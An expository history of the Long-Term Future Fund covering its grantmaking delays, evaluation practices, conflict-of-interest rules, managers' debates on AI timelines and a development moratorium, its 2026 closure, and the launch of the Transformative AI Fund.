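Zhang said the fund already had automatic reminders, but that once people ignored one deadline, they found it easier to ignore the next. The shortage of money added to the delays. The managers held on to applications that would have passed the old bar, tried to find other funders for them, and spent time on fundraising that they could have spent replying to applicants. Eth added that they deliberated longer over borderline cases because the competing projects were now better.

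Some of the harm may have lasted. JJ Hepburn wrote in reply to Parikh's August post that experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to shut down the organisation AI Safety Support. Hepburn did not say publicly what had gone wrong.

Zhang wanted to clear the backlog and then make managers responsible for each other's deadlines. Bergal thought the fund should go back to fixed rounds if it could not hire more full-time staff, especially a full-time chair, within a few months. In early 2025 the fund tried rounds again, promising a reply by 31 March to anyone who applied by 15 February.

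### One manager for most applications

The growth in applications also changed how the managers made decisions. In 2020 they had averaged the committee's scores. By 2023, Habryka said, one manager evaluated the vast majority of grants and the chair then did a quick check. Bergal had also described one manager plus her own "second eye" as the default in August. When asked how many people rated each application, Zhang answered two or three, and Eth explained that the number was higher for large grants, risky ones and those close to the bar. Zhang's figure of two would fit Habryka's and Bergal's accounts if he counted the chair.

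Because so few people read each application, more depended on who received it. If only one manager in five would see the danger in a project, there is an 80% chance that the application goes to a manager who misses it, leaving only the chair to notice. When asked which grants caused the most controversy, Habryka replied that the managers had hardly had time to discuss grants in recent months, so they had few chances to disagree.

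Bergal wrote in her reflections that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Most managers worked on it 3 to 10 hours a week, perhaps less by then, and nobody formally managed them. She counted herself among those who could not be relied on to work regular hours or keep track of deadlines. Her job had grown from assigning applications to running a small team whose members seldom spoke to each other. She took a fair share of the blame for the delays, but had no particular reason to think the grants had got worse.

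Rebecca Kagan, a former fund manager, was more worried about the grants themselves. Managers who were short of time relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions, which made applicants they already knew much more likely to get money. Ambitious new organisations did worse than individuals because they took longer to assess. Kagan wanted full-time managers, even if they had less expertise. Bergal had found that weaker evaluators made more work for her, because she could not trust their summaries and had to read the applications herself. She was confident that hiring less capable people would lead to worse grants, but unsure whether faster decisions would make up for that.

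To save time, Bergal had also stopped requiring detailed payout reports, and the fund listed its grants in a public database instead. Grantees could ask to be left out. From January 2022 to April 2023, 11% of the recommended money went to grants the fund did not report publicly. Bergal thought making more good grants mattered more than explaining them. Larks, who had wanted more disclosure of conflicts of interest in 2020, objected that this kept the information from donors.

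### How Zhang compared the fund with other funders

Sempere also asked how the fund compared with other grantmakers. Zhang regretted that no one in the field, including the fund, had carefully estimated what different grantmakers achieved, so he could offer only rough opinions. He guessed that the fund's marginal grants, the ones it would make with a little more money, did at least as much good per dollar as those of any other large longtermist funder.

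- **Open Philanthropy:** In 2021 and 2022 the fund had tried to use a similar bar, and Zhang saw little difference. Since June 2023 the shortage had pushed the fund's bar higher, so its marginal grants were noticeably better. He expected the gap to close by about October if fundraising went well.
- **Survival and Flourishing Fund:** Zhang thought some of its grants were rather bad and saw no sign that it had more big successes to make up for them.
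- **FTX Future Fund:** He thought it had done less good per dollar because it tried to spend a great deal very quickly.
- **Manifund and Lightspeed Grants:** It was too early to judge either. Lightspeed Grants was Habryka's new project and shared some applicants and evaluators with the fund.

Zhang was raising money for the fund at the time, so he had an interest in the answer. His claim about Open Philanthropy is plausible, but it is weak evidence of good judgement, because any funder that runs short of money and turns down all but its best applications will have better marginal grants. He mentioned one piece of outside evidence, that Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had both given the fund money to distribute, while the fund had never done the same for them. He conceded that the fund might just be more eager for power or less humble. He also counted it slightly against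 the fund that no institution had yet offered to cover its whole shortfall.

Zhang was harsher about how the fund treated people. He said it was slow, rarely told rejected applicants why they had failed and gave successful ones little advice. Until recently it had not offered to talk to its largest donors, and he suspected it was missing potential donors who might otherwise give nothing to longtermist work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changed its evaluators regularly so that applicants could not learn to write for their tastes. Zhang suspected that applicants could do this more easily with his own fund, and that public question sessions made it easier still, but he thought the openness was worth the risk.

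## AI priorities and independence in the 2023 session, and the fund's closure

Linch and colleagues opened the 2023 session by describing the fund with the same sentence about AI and pandemics that an anonymous commenter had called misleading in 2020. The sentence was even less accurate by 2023. A fund manager mentioned in the thread that nearly all of the fund's limited money was now going to alignment grants. The manager guessed that everyone at the fund probably considered AI the more likely existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or long-term potential. This guess rested on nobody having objected to the decision, which is weak evidence because the managers had hardly had time to discuss grants in recent months.

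The fund's managers disagreed when Neel Nanda asked which past grants they thought were mistakes. Daniel Eth thought the fund had made too many grants related to biology and had not favoured AI enough. Caleb Parikh replied that most of those grants dated from before the collapse of FTX, when money was plentiful, and that the fund should probably still support outstanding biosecurity work. Eth agreed about the timing, but he tended to score biology grants lower than the other managers and suspected that they also disagreed about strategy. Linchuan Zhang said he was less certain than many grantmakers about how projects compared, and might not have adjusted to the tighter budget. None of them named a grant, and Parikh warned that doing so could seem unfair to applicants.

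Donors could not easily check who was right. In the comments on *Long-Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), a fund manager admitted having no good breakdown of grants by cause, and guessed that the team explicitly estimated a project's value for only 5 to 20% of applications.

The managers could also choose only among the applications they received. When a commenter asked about animals and digital minds, Zhang said he expected most of what matters morally in the far future to happen in minds very unlike human ones, but he could recall few, if any, competitive applications to help such minds. Parikh remembered some grants for work on whether software could have experiences, and thought more such work could compete with AI safety if the funding bar fell. Lawrence Chan wanted more well-planned projects in AI governance, and Eth wanted new routes into alignment research for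 academics who disliked effective altruism.

### Timelines and the case for a halt

Greg Colbourn, a commenter, thought the fund was supporting the wrong kind of AI work. Colbourn asked the managers by what date they saw a 10% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and how likely doom would be if it came then. Eth's personal estimates, which were highly uncertain, were about a 30% chance of doom and a median of about 15 years to AGI. Eth had thought less about the 10% date but put it less than ten years away.

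The 30% figure excluded some outcomes that others might call disasters. In one, an AI takes most of the reachable universe for its own purposes but leaves the Milky Way to humanity. Colbourn thought an AI with slightly wrong goals would more likely leave people nothing, or keep a few in something like a zoo. Eth imagined a system that cared a little about human autonomy and more about other things. Colbourn asked why the system's stronger aims would not override its concern for autonomy, and Eth did not answer.

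Colbourn also urged Eth to remember the early 10% date when making grants. Eth replied that moving it by a few years would be unlikely to change the fund's decisions, though knowing the exact year of AGI would change some of them. Colbourn thought a 10% date of 2023 or 2024 mattered enormously, because alignment research would then probably not produce results in time. In that case, Colbourn argued, funders should move most of their money into campaigning for a global moratorium on AGI development, to allow more time. When Zhang asked which grants the fund had got wrong, Colbourn did not know who had applied, but listed two older organisations and eight campaigners and groups that had appeared since the release of GPT-4 that March, including PauseAI.

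Even with a 10% chance of AGI by the end of 2024, there was a 90% chance that researchers had longer. Colbourn's conclusion also depends on campaigners having a reasonable chance of winning a moratorium that made people safer, and the managers disagreed about that.

Chan strongly agreed that governance work of this kind was important, and had left technical research to work on governance full-time. Chan wanted to fund projects that would allow more time for alignment research, and had already supported some through Lightspeed Grants. But the Long-Term Future Fund did little to seek out projects, so what it could fund depended on who applied.

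Parikh was unsure whether such campaigns would do good or harm. He worried about an overhang, a build-up of unused computing power during a pause. If governments banned the largest training runs for five years while factories kept making chips, developers could use all the new chips at once when the ban ended, and AI might advance more abruptly than if nobody had paused. Parikh thought plans that avoided this problem had little chance of success. He did not think his view was common at the fund, though he had discussed it in depth with only one other manager. Colbourn answered that a sensible moratorium would last until the world agreed that stronger models were safe, and that a taboo could help enforce it, as with human cloning.

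Zhang mentioned lobbying California's government to make companies report dangerous AI failures, as an example of work that several groups could not do at once without getting in each other's way. He added that the law might also bar the fund from supporting projects aimed at legislation, because its legal host, Effective Ventures, was a charity. If so, some of the groups on Colbourn's list might have been ineligible whatever the managers thought of them.

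### Putting a price on a researcher

The commenter porby asked how much extra money in 2028 would be worth as much as one more full-time AI safety researcher starting in 2023. Lauro Langosco made a wild guess of $500,000 to $10 million, while Eth tried to calculate the amount.

Eth calculated how much money it would take to permanently fund a researcher who costs about $100,000 a year. At a 10% annual return, $1 million earns $100,000 a year, so the researcher is equivalent to a $1 million donation in 2023. That sum would grow to about $1.6 million by 2028 ($1 million × 1.1⁵).

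Eth assumed that:

- the field would still have one major donor, who cared about AI safety about as much as in 2023
- AI would not yet have changed the value of money, for instance by letting donors buy large amounts of AI research labour
- porby would have roughly the same giving opportunities as other donors, and these would be about as good as in 2023
- the researcher's pay would never rise and their career would never end

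Eth acknowledged that the last assumption was a simplification, since people retire and AI might take over their work. The 10% figure is also doubtful. Eth described it as the long-run return on US shares after inflation, but that return is usually estimated at about 7%, and 10% is closer to the return before inflation. The table shows how much these two points matter, though only its first row is Eth's.

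| Assumptions | Equivalent sum in 2023 | Equivalent sum in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% return, salary paid forever | $1.00 million | $1.61 million |
| 10% return, salary paid for 15 years (Eth's median time to AGI) | $0.76 million | $1.22 million |
| 7% return, salary paid forever | $1.43 million | $2.00 million |

All three results fall within Eth's final estimate of $1 million to $2 million, so the arithmetic is fairly robust. The quality of the researcher matters far more. Eth had in mind someone a little more promising than a new graduate of a leading university whose proposal did not excite the managers. Most of the value of such a grant comes from the chance that the person turns out to be surprisingly good. Eth thought a fair number of people might be worth ten times as much, and a rare few a hundred times. The method also values researchers at what they cost. Eth noted that the net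 value of someone only just worth funding may be much lower, because the salary could have paid for something else.

### Conflicts of interest and dependence on Open Philanthropy

Managers said little about their personal ties in the session. Zhang disclosed a small conflict of interest with one of the groups working on non-human minds, and said he would probably recuse himself if that group applied. He also wanted the next chair to have high professional integrity, which for him included not hiding the fund's mistakes from donors. He ranked integrity below technical knowledge, reliability and judgement only because he thought most people with those qualities would have it too.

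The rules in force were apparently still the beta version that Jonas Vollmer had posted. In 2022, his successor as head of EA Funds confirmed that it was the latest version and hoped to publish a polished one. The managers seem to have applied the policy loosely. Its default was recusal, but the new head said EA Funds often advised managers to carry on as usual, or to join the discussion but not vote.

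Zhang had described how he handled conflicts of interest in *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker* (2022). At first he withdrew over even small conflicts. Like Habryka, he came to think that this led to worse decisions. By 2022 he would definitely withdraw over a romantic relationship, very probably over a shared home or employer, and probably over a close friendship. He would only disclose weaker ties. He also tried not to become too friendly with grantees.

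That was difficult in such a small field. Parikh estimated from a quick look at about 200 applications that 50 to 60% of applicants had heard of the fund through the effective altruism community, including friends, local groups and events. In *COI policies for grantmakers*, Wise (2023) recommended that funders publish their conflict-of-interest rules or explain them to applicants, so that applicants could notice when a grantmaker broke them. Wise also thought grantmakers should not ask out people they had funded, at least until the funding relationship was over. For grantmakers who lived with applicants, Wise suggested disclosure without recusal, which was more lenient than the beta policy.

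The larger question about independence concerned Open Philanthropy, where the fund's chair, Asya Bergal, also worked. Zhang thought some of the fund's problems arose because Bergal was unsure whether her time did more good at the fund or at Open Philanthropy. He gave Open Philanthropy's opinion of an applicant little weight in his own evaluations, but if it had already funded a project, he spent less time checking whether the project could damage anyone's reputation. In technical fields such as biosecurity, he sometimes asked Open Philanthropy's staff to explain their decision. He planned to rely less on the organisation's judgement in future.

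The matching offer was meant to help the fund become independent, but in the short term it made the fund more dependent on Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of the money raised under the match, a larger share than it had provided in 2022.

Zhang had no plans to ask governments, companies or other big foundations for money. He thought companies would be easier to persuade than governments, but worried about safetywashing, in which a company makes small gifts to safety work to look responsible. He could imagine taking money from Microsoft or OpenAI and regretting the connection a few years later. He saw one advantage in the managers knowing little about their donors, since they could not tailor decisions to wishes they did not know. This did not protect them from pressure from Open Philanthropy, whose views they knew well.

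### The search for a chair

Bergal was due to leave in October 2023, and the fund advertised for a full-time chair on a salary of $120,000 to $240,000. Zhang did not put himself forward because he doubted he was reliable or technically knowledgeable enough. The new chair would have had to settle some basic disagreements, including whether the fund should concentrate on AI and how far it should oppose the interests of the big AI companies. The fund set a deadline of 17 November, but announced a few days later that people could still apply. It seems never to have appointed a full-time chair, and Parikh was leading it by the time it closed.

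In December 2023, the same grantmaking team launched a second fund, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund). The team planned to take a similar approach but work only on catastrophic risks from AI, according to ARM Fund's *Grants*. Donors who wanted to fund work on AI risk could now choose a fund named for it.

Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund was past its peak. Its median response time was 28 days in autumn 2023, almost unchanged, and some applicants still waited much longer. In *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (2026), Lowe Lundin, who leads the fund's successor, gave its final total as more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. The managers had recommended about $19 million of grants between January 2022 and March 2024, so more than half of the money seems to date from those 27 months. A commenter later asked whether the fund had given out only $750,000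 in 2025, a figure from its website that may have left out unpublished grants.

### Why the fund closed

EA Funds announced the closure on 11 August 2026. Parikh gave his reasons in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), and stressed that other managers might not share all of them. The managers had decided to step back, and they thought it right to close the fund because donors had trusted them personally. Parikh considered the fund's track record mostly a product of particular people's judgement, so a new team using the old name would have started with a reputation, good or bad, that it had not earned.

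The field had also changed since 2017, when few other funders made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several had large programmes for research, policy and career changes, and funders were discussing how to use billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. Parikh thought the field needed people who could spot neglected ideas and act on them quickly more than it needed people to read applications. He thought full-time grantmakers rarely developed this ability because they spent too little time doing research or running organisations. Some managers had also found work they considered more valuable. Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform through which several funders choose grants together.

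Parikh's last reason was legal. EA Funds had returned to CEA, and many of the grants that excited him most, such as those to individuals, to companies and for work close to policy, were awkward for a charity like CEA. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he noticed he was starting to limit what he would consider. He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it. Zhang had raised a similar problem with political grants three years earlier, under a different legal host.

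About $3.7 million remained. The managers kept control of three-quarters of it, roughly $2.8 million, for existing applicants and other longtermist projects, and gave the other $0.9 million or so to the new fund. They planned to distribute much of their share through the first round of Lightcone Commons, in which evaluators rank projects and each funder decides how much weight to give each evaluator. If several funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in total. The first round was expected to distribute $15 million to $25 million, with money from Jaan Tallinn, the ARM Fund and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

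This meant that the managers were sending donors' money through a platform that one of them had founded. To avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest, Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the fund's contribution, at most about $140,000. A commenter welcomed this but pointed out that bias in choosing recipients matters more than fees. In such a small field, many recipients would be friends or former colleagues of the people giving out the money. The commenter thought this was inevitable, and acceptable if everyone recognised it. The criticism is fair, because the waiver dealt only with fees and the managers announced no extra safeguards for choosing grants.

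### The Transformative AI Fund

The new fund's name refers to AI powerful enough to profoundly change society. Its main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risks through technical AI safety, AI governance, and supporting work such as forecasting and training. Lundin expects a small minority of grants to go to other questions, such as whether digital minds can have experiences. The fund will not support work on pandemics or nuclear weapons unless that work also involves AI. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* advises people who doubt that AI will be especially transformative or dangerous to give elsewhere. This is much clearer than the old fund's description.

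Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, works on the fund full-time. At the launch he was hiring one full-time colleague, who would spend more than 80% of their time on grants. Loïc Watine had been director of EA Funds since January 2026, and Parikh stayed on as an adviser. The team chose to rely on full-time grantmakers just as Parikh was arguing that full-time grantmaking seldom produces deep judgement. The old fund's delays are a good reason to try full-time staff, though a team this small may find it hard to replace someone who has a conflict of interest.

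The fund looks for people starting something new, including individuals and existing organisations with a new project. Most grants will be between $10,000 and $150,000, grants above $300,000 will be rare, and Lundin does not expect to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. He argued that donations from people made rich by AI would soon far exceed what existing organisations could use, so funders needed to help create new ones. Whether a pilot project happens can depend on a first grant of $25,000. Like the old fund, the new one will practise hits-based giving.

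Applications are always open, as they were for most of the old fund's last years. Lundin said he would not publish a response time until the team could meet it, and warned that replies would be slow at first. The fund will list its public grants in a database and publish quarterly reports that explain a selection of grants and give totals that include the private ones.

Neither the launch announcement nor the fund's own page includes rules on conflicts of interest. EA Funds may still apply an internal policy, but applicants cannot tell from these pages when a grantmaker should step aside, which Wise had wanted them to know. In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can tells donors that the fund has a similar remit to its predecessor but a different team, which the charity has not yet evaluated. Lundin asked people to judge the fund by its quarterly reports and promised the first one before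 the end of 2026.
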